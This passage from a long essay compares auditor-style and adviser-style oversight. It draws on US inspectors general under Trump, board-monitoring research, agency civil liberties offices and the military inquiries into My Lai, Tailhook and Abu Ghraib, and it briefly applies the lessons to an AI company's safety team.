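Joseph Cuffari, the IG at the Department of Homeland Security, investigated a $220 million advertising campaign about deportation that the department's secretary, Kristi Noem, had run. On 2 March 2026 he wrote to Congress that Noem and her team had "systematically obstructed" his office. He enclosed a response in which the department's top lawyer urged him not to communicate with Congress on the matter. Cuffari had seemed an unlikely critic of the Trump administration, since Trump had appointed him in his first term and, in 2024, other IGs had recommended that President Biden consider removing him for misconduct.

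This is close to how Congress meant the Act to work. An agency resisted, the IG took the matter to Congress, and members of both parties confronted Noem when she testified. Trump then dismissed her in connection with the campaign. Executive Functions suggests a less flattering explanation, that the White House already wanted her gone.

The Labor Department's IG, Anthony D'Esposito, was a former Republican congressman confirmed by the Senate in December 2025. He investigated allegations against the Labor Secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, that included travel fraud and improperly steering grants. Her chief of staff and deputy chief of staff resigned. The essay has no explanation for why the White House allowed the investigation, since the secretary still seemed to be in the President's favour.

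Both cases count against the view that loyal appointees simply protect the administration. In each, the IG was investigating a cabinet secretary, and the President, who could have dismissed the IG, let the investigation continue. The Act was written for this kind of conflict, since most of its protections restrain the agency head. An IG whose findings threaten the President's own policy has much less protection.

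### The part of the 2022 law that held

The 2022 reform that tightened the notice rule also changed who takes over when an IG leaves. Trump had dismissed IGs in his first term and replaced some with loyalists. Under the new law, the "first assistant", whom the IG can designate in advance, takes over automatically. The President may choose someone else, but only a senior official from the IG community who has served there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. The President must also give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons.

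The administration has mostly complied. Executive Functions found that every time Trump passed over a first assistant, he chose from the permitted group and wrote to Congress to explain. In the letters, he insists that he is writing out of courtesy and that they "should not be interpreted as a concession" that Congress can limit his removal power. Most Senate-confirmed IG posts are vacant, so acting officials or career staff run those offices.

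The President therefore ignored the law's notice rule but largely followed its succession rule, perhaps partly because the two operate differently. The notice rule depends on the President giving notice before he dismisses an IG, and a court can undo little after the dismissal. Under the succession rule, the deputy takes over automatically when the post falls vacant, so a President who wants a loyalist in charge must take a visible and legally doubtful step to install one.

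Opinions differ on whether acting IGs are independent enough. The IGs' council has argued that a permanent IG can set new policies with more authority and will always seem more independent. An acting IG who wants the permanent job also has a reason to please the people who fill it. But some IGs and their staff told GAO in a survey that acting IGs are no less independent, since they have the same legal powers and are usually career officials who value independence.

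By the time of the Executive Functions essay, the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's nominees, most of whom had ties to his administration. One of them, T. March Bell at HHS, described his role as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump" and the head of the department. That is closer to an adviser's job than to the one Congress set out in 1978. Members of the IGs' council have since elected another of the eight, Cheryl Mason of Veterans Affairs, to lead it. The essay concludes that it is better to have career officials quietly run these offices than to confirm more loyalists. That seems right based on the evidence from the Pentagon, although the evidence from the Labor Department suggests the opposite.

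### Can Congress limit the President's power to dismiss an IG?

The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer and competition law, and a statute had let the President remove its commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit violates the Constitution, and it overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed it.

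The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. Article II gives "the executive power" to one person, the President. An official who uses part of that power must therefore answer to him, and he can only ensure this if he can dismiss the official at will. The majority also relied on history, including debates in the first Congress, which in the majority's view had accepted the President's removal power in 1789.

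The argument has some force for IGs because they belong to the executive branch, issue subpoenas and conduct criminal investigations. If nobody could dismiss an IG who misused those powers, the IG would be accountable to no one. In 2024, Cuffari's colleagues thought the President should consider removing him, a recommendation the President could not act on without the power to remove IGs.

Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the founders' generation disagreed about it, so the Court should not have treated the matter as clear. Another reply, specific to IGs, is that they cannot order an agency to change anything, so the President keeps control of policy even when an IG reports something unwelcome. The notice rule limits him even less, because he can still dismiss the IG after giving a month's notice and an explanation.

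*Slaughter* did not take any protection away from Storch and his colleagues, because the IGs of the large departments never had for-cause protection. (The Postal Service's IG has it, which is rare.) Some observers had wanted Congress to let Presidents remove IGs only for cause, but the decision makes that reform much riskier because the courts might now strike it down.

The effect on the notice rule is unsettled. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". An IG mostly examines the government itself, though it also examines contractors. The Court also did not decide how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a supervisor below the President. An IG might be one, because the Act puts the IG under the agency head's general supervision.

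One later ruling suggests that Congress can still place some limits on the removal of officials. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that a federal judge ruled in October 2026 that the dismissal of a Manhattan prosecutor was unlawful. He rejected the administration's claim that Congress cannot restrict the removal of such officials. The ruling is encouraging for the fired IGs, but it gives them little legal support because it is one trial judge's decision about a different job under a different law.

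*Slaughter* does not directly affect protections that do not limit the president's power to remove an IG. Congress can still give an IG a separate budget and require public reports, and the Senate can still refuse to confirm a nominee whose independence it doubts.

### Who defends the inspector?

An IG's "independence" usually covers both the legal rules on what nobody may do to the IG and the willingness of some outside body to act when a person breaks or works around those rules. The events of 2025 and 2026 showed that an IG can have more of one than the other. Storch had the legal protections but got little outside help, and a favourable reading of the law did not return him to his office. Stebbins had a weaker legal position but the support of two senior senators.

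Executive Functions argues that IGs had built up a culture of independence that went further than the law, partly because members of Congress protected them. It blames Congress for much of the decline since, and says that even Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator with a long record of championing IGs, has done little to protect them. A President faces almost no consequences for ignoring the notice rule when no one in Congress objects.

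When an IG leaves office, the deputy takes over without any action by Congress, and the law already requires an IG to publish reports. The rules about dismissal and funding are more fragile, because they depend on someone responding after the President has acted.

An AI developer that wanted an auditor could copy most of the Act into a charter for its safety team. The charter might promise the board 30 days' notice before the chief executive dismissed the head of safety, and name a deputy to take over automatically. The automatic succession would be fairly easy to carry out. The notice would help only if the directors would overrule the chief executive during those 30 days and the chief executive could not replace them for trying.

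## The argument that a trusted adviser learns more and changes more

A charter like that would protect a safety team whose findings the chief executive dislikes. But the team first has to learn what the company is doing, and then persuade someone to change it. People who favour the adviser model think an adviser is better at both. Their argument has four premises:

1. Leaders tell more to someone who works for them.
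2. Someone who hears of a plan early can help prevent harm, while an auditor often arrives after it.
3. Leaders act more readily on advice they asked for.
4. An adviser who works alongside the staff understands the work better.

Much of the useful evidence comes from outside the IG system. Economists have studied company boards, which both advise and monitor the chief executive. Legal scholars have studied the small offices that Congress put inside security agencies to protect civil liberties.

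### What leaders keep to themselves

The Army makes the IG a commander's confidant on the premise that a trusted adviser learns more, and the CIA's leaders feared losing candour if their IG became independent. Timothy Edgar's career seems to support the premise too. As a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, he had testified to Congress against expanded surveillance, a subject on which most information was secret. Around 2006 he went to work for the director of national intelligence as a civil liberties adviser. In Brookings' *Beyond Snowden* (2016), he describes his surprise that senior officials took a chance on him.

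Officials could tell a colleague with a security clearance things they could not tell a campaigner. But a statutory IG at an intelligence agency also has a clearance, so Edgar's story is better evidence for working inside an organisation than for working for its leader.

Adams and Ferreira (2007) gave the premise a more exact form in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. The board in their model advises the chief executive and also monitors him, which means that it can sometimes overrule him. Events run in this order:

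1. The shareholders choose a board. A friendly board wants roughly what the chief executive wants, while an independent board is closer to the shareholders.
2. The chief executive learns something about the company that the board does not know, and he decides whether to share it.
3. The board gives advice, which is better if he has shared. It also decides how hard to monitor him. Harder monitoring takes effort but makes it more likely that the board will take the decision out of his hands.
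4. Whoever ends up in control chooses the project.

The chief executive wants the board's advice because it improves the choices he makes himself, but he dislikes losing control because the board would choose differently. Sharing information gets him more advice but also raises the risk of losing control, since a board that knows more has more to gain from taking over and so monitors harder. He may accept that risk with a friendly board but keep quiet with a strict one. Shareholders can therefore do better with a friendlier board than they would otherwise want.

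A much simplified version fits on one line. The chief executive shares when

A > (p₁ − p₀) × L

where A is the value of the advice to him and L is his loss if the board overrules him. The chance that it does so is p₁ if he shares and p₀ if he does not. Suppose A is 10 and L is 40, and take some invented probabilities:

| | Friendly board | Strict board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of overruling him if he keeps quiet (p₀) | 10% | 10% |
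| Chance of overruling him if he shares (p₁) | 25% | 50% |
| Expected cost to him of sharing | 6 | 16 |
| What he does | Shares | Keeps quiet |

Here the strict board gives poor advice, and it overrules him only 10% of the time, compared with 25% for the friendly board, because it doesn't know what to object to.

### When the monitor can look for itself

The result depends on the gap between p₁ and p₀, which exists only if the board has no other way to learn what the chief executive knows. If the strict board can read the company's files, it will overrule him half the time whether he talks or not, so he loses nothing by talking and gains the board's advice. The board can achieve the same thing by treating his silence as a bad sign and intervening more often in response.

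A statutory IG has direct access to the agency's records, so there is little reason to expect that an agency head can hide their contents from the IG. A safety team that runs its own tests on an AI model has similar access, at least to the test results.

However, an IG with a right to records may still have trouble getting them. Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, credits the Justice Department's IG with at least a decade of critical and effective reviews, but adds that the office had recently complained of delays in getting information. Files are also incomplete. A general's private doubts about a plan may not appear in any document, and staff who expect an auditor to read their messages may write fewer of them. The first premise is strongest for this unrecorded knowledge.

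The model also assumes that the chief executive values the advice. If he thinks the board has nothing useful to tell him, A is zero and he gains nothing by confiding in it, however friendly it is.

Neither kind of IG can overrule anyone, so for an agency head, the loss L comes from what Congress or the public does after reading the report. An adviser who reports only to the leader poses almost no such threat and so should hear the most. But the information then goes no further than the adviser and the leader, who already had it, so it makes a difference only if the adviser can change the leader's mind.

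An adviser also wants the leader to confide in them again next month, which gives them a reason to soften what they say today. A model with only one round of decisions leaves this out. Outsiders may never notice the softening, because the adviser can describe it as tact. An auditor with a legal right to the files has less to lose by being blunt. So a leader may tell an adviser more than they would tell an auditor, but the adviser may be less frank in return, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

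### What happens when boards monitor more

In *The costs of intense board monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) looked for this trade-off in American companies from the S&P 1500 share index. They counted a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three main oversight committees (audit, executive pay and director nomination).

These boards were better monitors on three measures. Chief executives' departures were more closely tied to poor company performance. Executives received less pay above the level the researchers' benchmarks predicted. Companies also did less "earnings management", which means using accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother than they were.

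But the same boards gave weaker strategic advice. Their companies made worse acquisitions and innovated less, and their managers were more short-sighted. Faleye and colleagues' results on market value suggest that the loss of advice outweighed the gain in monitoring. This was especially so at companies that, like AI developers, depended on acquisitions or innovation for their value or had complex operations.

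This supports the general claim that oversight can crowd out advice, but it does not show that chief executives were hiding things. The directors may have been short of time. *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, a later article for managers by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review, says that the shift towards oversight had dramatically increased the workload on these committees. The share of independent directors serving on more than one committee rose from 48% in 2000 to 61% in 2011. If workload is the cause, a company can fix the problem by appointing more people, without making anyone friendlier to management.

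It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because companies do not choose their boards at random. A company with weak prospects might appoint a stricter board, and the weak prospects could then explain the bad acquisitions. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, in a survey of research on boards, warn that many such studies can best be read as joint statements about how firms select directors and what the directors then do. (Adams is also one of the economists behind the friendly-boards model, so she is hardly hostile to the idea.)

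A later study supports the adviser model, but only for some companies. *Costs and Benefits of "Friendly" Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (Schmidt, 2015) measured a board's friendliness by the social ties between the chief executive and directors. Investors responded better to a company's acquisitions under a friendly board when the company had a lot to gain from its board's advice, and worse when it mostly needed monitoring.

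All of this research measures success by what is good for shareholders. A safety team exists partly to protect people who own no shares, and those people might benefit from a board that slows down innovation. The studies are therefore better evidence about how a monitor gets information than about how much monitoring a dangerous technology needs.

### Early enough to prevent harm

The second premise is the easiest to accept. An adviser in the planning meeting can object before anyone has signed a contract or trained a model. Sinnar calls this approach "rights by design" when it is applied to civil liberties, and she finds that internal advisers are often involved earlier than outside reviewers.

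Some harms happen only because nobody involved thought about them. In 1975 Senator Walter Mondale asked Benson Buffham, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), whether he had worried about the legality of listening to Americans' phone calls without warrants. According to Schlanger's *Infiltrate the NSA*, Buffham replied that this aspect "didn't enter into the discussion". Even an adviser with no power could have raised the question.

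When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002, it included an Officer for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. The officer's staff handled complaints and, from 2004, also had a statutory role in shaping policy. A 2007 law required the department to tell the officer about proposed policy changes in advance and to include the officer when it considered new programmes. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who ran the office in 2010 and 2011, credits it in *What's Behind DHS's Abuses* with a key role in improving the department's policies against sexual abuse in immigration detention. She is praising her own former office, but an adviser could plausibly have had this influence, since few officials would openly defend such abuse.

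Early knowledge is much less useful when the leader wants the harmful policy. During the first Trump administration, the department separated migrant families at the border without recording where the family members were. Schlanger says that the civil rights staff raised the alarm inside the government and then outside it. They had no authority to stop the separations. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, who reviewed her research for Jotwell in 2013, was roughly right to think that such offices could reduce neglect even if they were helpless against deliberate abuse.

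Early involvement also makes later criticism harder, which is why Army IGs comment on draft policies without approving them. But an IG who comments on a draft still has an interest in that advice proving good.

### Influence without authority

*Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger, 2014) gives the fullest account of why a leader would listen to someone who can't give orders. Schlanger uses the deliberately vague term "office of goodness" for any small office that Congress or a president places inside an agency to protect a value that limits or conflicts with the agency's main mission. Her central example is the DHS civil rights office, and a safety team at a company racing to release models is in much the same position.

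*Offices of Goodness* lists nine tools that these offices can use:

- joining working groups
- reviewing documents before the agency can approve them
- giving advice
- training staff and giving technical help
- reviewing programmes
- investigating complaints
- meeting outside groups
- producing documents
- reporting to Congress

Several of these are also part of a military IG's job. None allows the office to overrule the people who run the agency's operations.

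The tools work partly because leaders want the office's public approval. An agency accused of violating privacy would like its own privacy office to endorse a programme publicly, and the office can ask for changes first. Vermeule adds that such an office can also alert outsiders by raising a "fire alarm", so an agency that wants to avoid one will deal with objections in advance.

These examples weaken the third premise, because the leader in them isn't acting out of trust. The office has influence because Congress, campaigners or the courts might take its side. Schlanger concludes that an office's influence and its staff's commitment both depend crucially on this kind of outside support. Her successful adviser, like an auditor, has an audience besides the leader. That is a problem for the pure adviser model, in which only the leader hears the advice.

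The NSA's civil liberties office, whose first director started in January 2014, had much less leverage. Most of the agency's programmes were secret, so the office could rarely approve them in public or appeal to outside groups. Schlanger thought the NSA might be able to ignore the office's views "with little consequence". Colleagues can also exclude an adviser quietly, by leaving them off a distribution list or not inviting them to a meeting.

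Her remedy was to make the adviser's access routine. For example, the NSA could require a written assessment of the privacy risks before it started certain programmes, and report every year on what each kind of surveillance had contributed. The office would then not have to ask to be included each time, and its staff would look less like they were seeking power. A company could adopt this fairly easily by requiring the safety team's written comments before each decision to train or release a model.

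An adviser can question whether a lawful programme is worth running, which is one advantage over a monitor who only checks compliance. In March 2004 James Comey, then deputy attorney general, refused to reauthorise the bulk collection of data about Americans' internet communications because he thought the programme lacked proper legal authority. Four months later, at the urging of Comey and his colleagues, a surveillance court approved the same collection under a different legal theory. The lawyers had asked whether the programme was lawful, and Schlanger wants somebody inside to ask whether it is also worth doing. That question is riskier for the person asking it, because colleagues accept that an agency must obey the law but have no similar duty to accept an adviser's judgement.

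Sinnar is more doubtful about how much advisers can change. She compared the DHS civil rights office with two bodies she calls external reviewers, the Justice Department's IG and an independent board on privacy and civil liberties. In her account, the advisers could improve compliance and make small changes to policy, but they struggled to achieve larger reforms when officials had no political reason to want them. The reviewers sometimes succeeded by publishing information that lawmakers, courts and the public could use to apply pressure.

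Sinnar compares only three institutions, and she says that committed leaders explain part of the difference. She also warns that outside pressure works only on issues outsiders care about and is largely unavailable where secrecy is greatest. Her comparison is still a serious problem for the claim that advisers change more. Advisers may well bring about more small changes and reviewers more large ones.

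### Understanding the work without adopting its assumptions

The fourth premise sounds like common sense. When Rebecca Richards set up the NSA's civil liberties office, she recruited five people from within the agency, partly because they helped her understand how it worked. They also already had security clearances, which could take outsiders many months to get. Only one of her early recruits was a privacy expert from outside the agency.

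However, people who understand an organisation because they built their careers in it may also share its view of what is normal. Schlanger describes the danger as capture by colleagues. The more an office takes part in decisions, the more pressure its staff feel to go along with them, because they want to get on with their co-workers and advance their careers. She recommends keeping staff in touch with privacy professionals elsewhere and creating enough jobs for them outside the agency that their careers don't depend on pleasing it.

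The purpose of an adviser's work can change, as it did at the DHS office. The office met with communities that had complaints about their treatment, and Sinnar found that it redirected part of this outreach to serve the department's counterterrorism goals. People who thought they were meeting a protector of their rights could reasonably have become suspicious. She found that every kind of rights office faces pressure to serve its agency's goals, but internal advisers seem especially susceptible.

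Working for the leader doesn't always put an adviser close to the work, either. The Center for American Progress's *Building Meaningful Civil Rights and Liberties Oversight at the DHS* (2019) describes a department where most employees work for largely autonomous agencies under a fairly small headquarters. Congress placed the civil rights office in that headquarters, near the secretary but some distance from the border agents whose conduct it reviewed. An auditor stationed with the agents could have understood their work better.

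### When the leader no longer wants advice

In March 2025 DHS sent layoff notices to the entire staff of the civil rights office and two smaller offices that handled complaints about immigration services and detention. A department spokeswoman told ProPublica that the civil rights staff had often acted as "internal adversaries" who slowed down operations. Schlanger replied that Congress had created the office to slow down operations that threatened civil rights. A year later, *Denouncing into the Void* (2026), a report by WOLA and another human rights group, still called on the department to reverse the cuts.

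The office had more protection than most advisers get. Congress had put its duties into law and required the department to give it staff and information. The department still sent the staff dismissal notices. It argued that the law mentioned only an "Officer" and so did not oblige it to keep a whole office. Schlanger calls this nonsense, and the reading does seem strained, since one person could hardly do everything Congress had assigned.

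The office of the same department's statutory IG, Joseph Cuffari, was still operating in March 2026, when he told Congress that Secretary Noem had obstructed it. That comparison favours the auditor, but the IG was not doing the work that the department had cut. According to Schlanger, the IG's office concentrates almost entirely on criminal misconduct rather than on policies that violate people's rights.

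## Three military inquiries: My Lai, Tailhook and Abu Ghraib

An adviser can easily report to the leader who requested the inquiry when the fault lies lower down, but doing so is awkward when that leader may have caused or ignored the trouble. The Army requires accusations against a commander to go to someone more senior, but this helps only if somebody makes an accusation and the more senior person is not also at fault.

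Three scandals put military inspectors in this position: the killing of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, the assaults at a convention of naval aviators in 1991, and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq in 2003. Each led to several inquiries into much the same events, so the findings of investigators close to the leadership can be compared with those of investigators further from it.

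### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, soldiers of the Army's Americal Division killed many unarmed people in the South Vietnamese village of Son My, which Americans knew as My Lai. Almost all of the dead were old men, women and children. *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up* (Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz, 1976) reprints the Army's later finding that the soldiers killed at least 175 people and possibly more than 400.

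The first inquiry came from inside the division. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had landed to rescue some of the villagers, complained about what he had seen, and Colonel Oran Henderson, who commanded the brigade involved, investigated. According to Time's *My Lai*, Henderson questioned the company's captain, Ernest Medina, and asked a group of soldiers whether they had seen anyone shoot civilians. They said no. Henderson concluded that about 20 civilians had died in shelling and crossfire, dismissed Vietnamese reports of a massacre as enemy propaganda, and reported his findings to the division's commander, Major General Samuel Koster. No one alerted Washington for many months.

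Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier, heard about the killings from men who had been there. On 29 March 1969 he wrote a five-page letter and sent copies to the President, 23 members of Congress and the Pentagon's leaders. General William Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, passed it to the Army's IG with orders to investigate.

Colonel William Wilson asked for the My Lai case. His office mostly dealt with procurement irregularities, and he was its only investigator with infantry combat experience. He describes the inquiry in *I Had Prayed to God That This Thing Was Fiction…*, published in American Heritage. He could order serving soldiers to appear but could not subpoena the many witnesses who had left the Army. He wore his uniform and medals to the interviews and told witnesses that Westmoreland had ordered the inquiry, because he thought most soldiers trusted Westmoreland. Several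 men told him that they might have said something different to an officer without a combat record.

The interviews ran from 29 April to 16 July 1969. Everything in Ridenhour's letter was hearsay, so Wilson traced the men Ridenhour had named and then others who had been in the village. Thompson picked Lieutenant William Calley out of a line-up as the officer he had confronted there, and Thompson's door gunner supported his account. Wilson particularly wanted to find Paul Meadlo, who had lost a foot to a mine the day after the massacre. Meadlo had left before the soldiers could settle on a shared version of events. He confessed in a motel in Indiana that he and Calley had shot into a group of about 80 villagers.

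Wilson returned to Washington the next day to report that the massacre had happened. Westmoreland had the case moved to criminal investigators, and the Army charged Calley on 5 September. The public knew almost nothing about it until November, when the journalist Seymour Hersh broke the story. In his report, which The Pulitzer Prizes reproduces, Hersh wrote that the IG's office had done most of the investigating.

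Wilson had also questioned Colonel Henderson, who remembered Thompson telling him in tears that the troops had been shooting wildly. Henderson had thought Thompson was new and inexperienced. So the IG's inquiry turned up evidence about the failed first inquiry, although Wilson's main task was to find out what one company had done.

Two weeks after Hersh's first story, Westmoreland and the Secretary of the Army ordered a separate inquiry into the cover-up. They asked Lieutenant General William Peers to determine whether the original investigations had been adequate and whether anyone had suppressed information. According to the Department of the Army (1970), he was to examine events only up to the arrival of Ridenhour's letter, which left out the IG's own inquiry and the Army's months of near silence after it. But Peers widened the inquiry to include what had happened in the village, because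 he could not judge the early reports without knowing that. He also asked for a distinguished civilian lawyer to join him, partly so that the public would accept the inquiry as objective.

Peers concluded that people at every level of command in the division had helped suppress the facts, knowingly or not. His team also established that a second company had carried out another massacre nearby on the same day. Wilson, whom the Army had ordered to join the team, puts the death toll there at 97.

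Peers was a serving general who reported to the Army's leaders, so his inquiry succeeded without being independent of the Army. Robert MacCrate, a civilian lawyer who helped run it, thought the Army's own resources and technical competence had been essential. His role may have biased him, but his claim is plausible because few outsiders could have reconstructed a battalion-sized operation from its radio logs and maps.

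The Army did much less with the findings. Peers listed 30 people for their part in the massacre or the cover-up. Courts-martial convicted Calley and acquitted three others, and the Army dropped the charges against twelve more before trial. It demoted Koster by one rank but never tried him. It also kept the report secret for more than four years. Goldstein and colleagues asked whether the trouble was "an incapacity of the military to sit in judgment of itself". The investigators had done their job, but they had no say in how their superiors acted on the findings.

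One official's recollection casts doubt on the IG's role. In ADST's *My Lai atrocity and cover up in the midst of Vietnam* (2014), an oral history of American diplomats, an official posted to the province after the massacre recalls that the IG and other Army inquiries came "in a very desultory way" and found nothing until the story broke. He may be remembering a different visit, since the interviews Wilson describes all took place in the United States and an official in Vietnam would not have seen them.

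### Tailhook

The Tailhook Association is a private society of naval aviators. About 5,000 people attended its convention at the Las Vegas Hilton in September 1991. Men lined a corridor outside the squadrons' party rooms and grabbed women who walked past. One of the women, Lieutenant Paula Coughlin, a Navy helicopter pilot, complained to the admiral she worked for. He did little, and some weeks later she wrote to a more senior admiral. The Navy then began two investigations. The Naval Investigative Service (NIS), the Navy's criminal investigation agency, investigated the assaults, and the Naval IG, Rear Admiral George Davis, investigated the other issues.

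The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Tailhook 91 Part 1* (1992), which examined how the Navy had investigated itself, reports that Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett had asked for an inquiry into all noncriminal abuses connected with the Tailhook convention. Under Secretary Dan Howard gave Davis a written order that covered alcohol, sexual abuse and the general climate, but then told him orally to look only at the Navy's "business relationship" with the association.

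About three weeks later, Davis saw that this was too narrow. He told the DoD IG that he had proposed a large team to examine the Navy's culture, how commanders had treated victims' complaints, and noncriminal misconduct. By Davis's account, Howard replied that the Naval IG lacked the resources and should rely on the NIS's interviews. Howard did not remember the conversation. Davis assigned six people, who also had other work. The NIS sent him information slowly and sometimes stopped sending it.

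Davis found that squadron leaders had tolerated the behaviour for years, but he interviewed very few of the senior people who had attended Tailhook and blamed no individual for what happened. He said that blaming individuals would have looked like a "witch hunt" and distracted the Navy from fixing its culture. His approach resembles the Army's sensible practice of leaving names out of inspection reports, but an inquiry that blames the culture lets senior leaders escape responsibility when they are part of the root cause.

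The leaders had good reason to worry, because Garrett himself, the Navy's top admiral and more than 30 other serving admirals and Marine generals had been at the convention. The NIS interviewed about 2,100 witnesses, nearly all of them junior officers, and did not systematically ask whether they had seen an admiral near the assaults. Its commander, Rear Admiral Williams, repeatedly wanted to close the case. Barbara Pope, an assistant secretary of the Navy, complained at weekly meetings from November 1991 to April 1992 that nobody was questioning senior officers. Howard nevertheless told the DoD IG that he was surprised to learn, when the reports came out, that nobody had interviewed the squadron commanders.

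After the Navy released its reports, Pope threatened to resign unless the commanders whose squadrons had hosted the worst parties faced consequences. Garrett then asked for options and, in June 1992, ordered interviews with all the squadron commanders. Pope was not an inspector, but her case shows that an inside adviser can sometimes get an institution to act by being willing to resign.

On 18 June Garrett asked the DoD IG to examine the whole affair. By then the press had learned that the NIS's main report omitted an interview that placed him in one of the party rooms. He resigned on 26 June.

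The DoD IG's first report concluded that the Navy's failures came from trying to limit criticism of itself and its senior officials. It found that several witnesses contradicted Garrett's sworn statement that he had not gone into the party rooms that year, but it found no evidence that this had affected his handling of the investigations. The NIS agent on the case had left out the interview for her own reasons, apparently without pressure from anyone.

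The second report, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Tailhook 91 Part 2* (1993), covered the convention itself.

| | Navy's investigations | DoD IG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People interviewed | About 2,100 | Over 2,900 |
| Women identified as victims of assault | 26 | 83 |
| Assault suspects in the final report | 3 | 23 |
| Admirals and generals who attended | Hardly any interviewed | Files on 35 sent for review |

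The DoD IG also identified seven men as victims, and it implicated 117 officers in assault, indecent exposure, other misconduct or failures of leadership. Besides its independence, it had the advantages of over 40 investigators, the Navy's files and months of publicity. But it started ten months after the convention, when witnesses were scattered around the world. The Navy had also interviewed many people, so its much lower count probably had more to do with whom it interviewed and what it asked them than with the number of interviews.

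The Department of Defense Inspector General also had failings. Its officials met the Navy's leaders in May 1992 and raised concerns about the missing interviews, but they opened their inquiry only when Garrett asked for one. In September the Inspector General called the Navy's investigation of the assaults "generally satisfactory". Five months later it counted more than three times as many assaulted women as the Navy had.

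The first report also concluded that no particular reorganisation would have prevented the failure. A directive already required the services to tell the DoD IG about allegations against senior officials, but it depended on Davis, an admiral, reporting his own service's leaders to an outsider, and he had not done so.

In *Statement by Acting Secretary of the Navy*, O'Keefe (1992) announced changes on the day the first report came out. He raised the Naval IG's post from two stars to three and made it the holder's last active-duty job, so that future IGs would have no later promotion to protect. IGs in lower commands would keep the Naval IG informed about sensitive cases. A civilian answering directly to the Secretary would run the NIS. Williams and the Navy's top uniformed lawyer retired, but Howard kept his job. In October 1993 The White Falcon (1993), a Navy base newspaper, printed the next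 Secretary's decisions on 35 admirals and generals. He took action on 33, including a formal letter of censure for one.

Unlike the DoD IG, O'Keefe mainly blamed poor coordination and said that nobody had known who was in charge. That was true, but poor coordination should have led the Navy to miss junior and senior witnesses alike, and it mostly missed the senior ones. Even if the NIS started with the people nearest the assaults, that does not explain why it still had not questioned the admirals six months later.

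### Abu Ghraib

American soldiers abused Iraqi detainees at Abu Ghraib prison near Baghdad in late 2003. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who commanded American forces in Iraq, asked Major General Antonio Taguba to investigate the military police brigade that ran the prison. Taguba reported numerous incidents of sadistic abuse between October and December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Prison Inquiry*.

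On 10 February 2004, more than two months before photographs of the abuse became public, the acting Secretary of the Army told the Army's IG to assess detention and interrogation in Afghanistan and Iraq. The inspectors compared policies and procedures with what units were doing. They wrote that their inspection was "not an investigation of any specific incidents or units", as quoted in the summary that accompanies the ACLU's *CIA Copy of DOA Inspector General Report* (2004). The Department of the Army Inspector General's *Detainee Operations Inspection* (2004) also excluded the prison at Guantanamo Bay and the operations of the CIA and the Defense Department's human intelligence service.

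That July the acting Secretary, Les Brownlee, and other Army leaders presented the findings to a Senate committee. The inspectors had counted 94 alleged cases of abuse but found no systemwide failure behind them. The leaders blamed a few "bad apples" and poor supervision, not training, doctrine or policy, according to *Bad Troops, Poor Leaders Responsible for Detainee Abuses* (Gilmore, 2004), an article from the military's own press service.

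A month later the Independent Panel to Review DoD Detention Operations (2004), led by former defence secretary James Schlesinger, reached a different conclusion. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld had asked for the panel's views, according to the Department of Defense's *Press Conference with Members of the Independent Panel* (2004). The panel found that responsibility for the abuses extended beyond some individuals and a few leaders to people and institutions at higher levels. It also found that harsh interrogation techniques meant for Guantanamo had spread to Afghanistan and Iraq without the limits that applied at Guantanamo.

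The inspectors could hardly have traced that route, because their inspection did not cover Guantanamo. They could say whether units in Iraq understood the Army's detention policy, but to explain how a competing set of rules had reached Abu Ghraib, they would have had to examine decisions by Rumsfeld's office, over which the Army's IG had no authority.

The inspectors answered the question they had been given, and reviewing procedures can help improve them. The Army also made an exception to its usual policy and posted the unclassified part of the report online without redactions, as the Department of the Army Inspector General's covering memo directed. But the inspection had not investigated the incidents, so it was a mistake to treat it as good evidence of what had caused them.

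A third inquiry began in spring 2004, when Sanchez appointed Major General George Fay to investigate a military intelligence brigade at the prison. Fay was junior to Sanchez, so he was badly placed to investigate Sanchez's headquarters. The inquiry expanded in June, when General Paul Kern, who outranked Sanchez, appointed Lieutenant General Anthony Jones to look at people and organisations outside the brigade. UC Davis' *Investigation of Intelligence Activities at Abu Ghraib* gives these dates and ranks. The combined investigation documented over 40 incidents, including the death of a detainee, according to an ACLU summary. Jones found that Sanchez and his deputy had failed to ensure proper oversight of detention and interrogation.

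| Inquiry | Who ordered it | What it covered | How far up it placed responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taguba | Sanchez | The military police brigade | The brigade's commander |
| Army IG | Acting Secretary of the Army | Army detention procedures in Iraq and Afghanistan | Individual soldiers and some of their leaders |
| Fay | Sanchez | The military intelligence brigade | The brigade's leaders |
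| Jones | Kern | People and organisations outside that brigade | Sanchez's headquarters |
| Schlesinger panel | Rumsfeld | Detention across the Defense Department | The department's leadership |

In general, an inquiry's terms limited how senior a person it could blame, and most of these inquiries assigned blame up to that limit but no higher. The Schlesinger panel had the widest remit, but it relied heavily on the other inquiries' work, and a memo by the Independent Panel to Review DoD Detention Operations called the CIA's role "a gap in our coverage".

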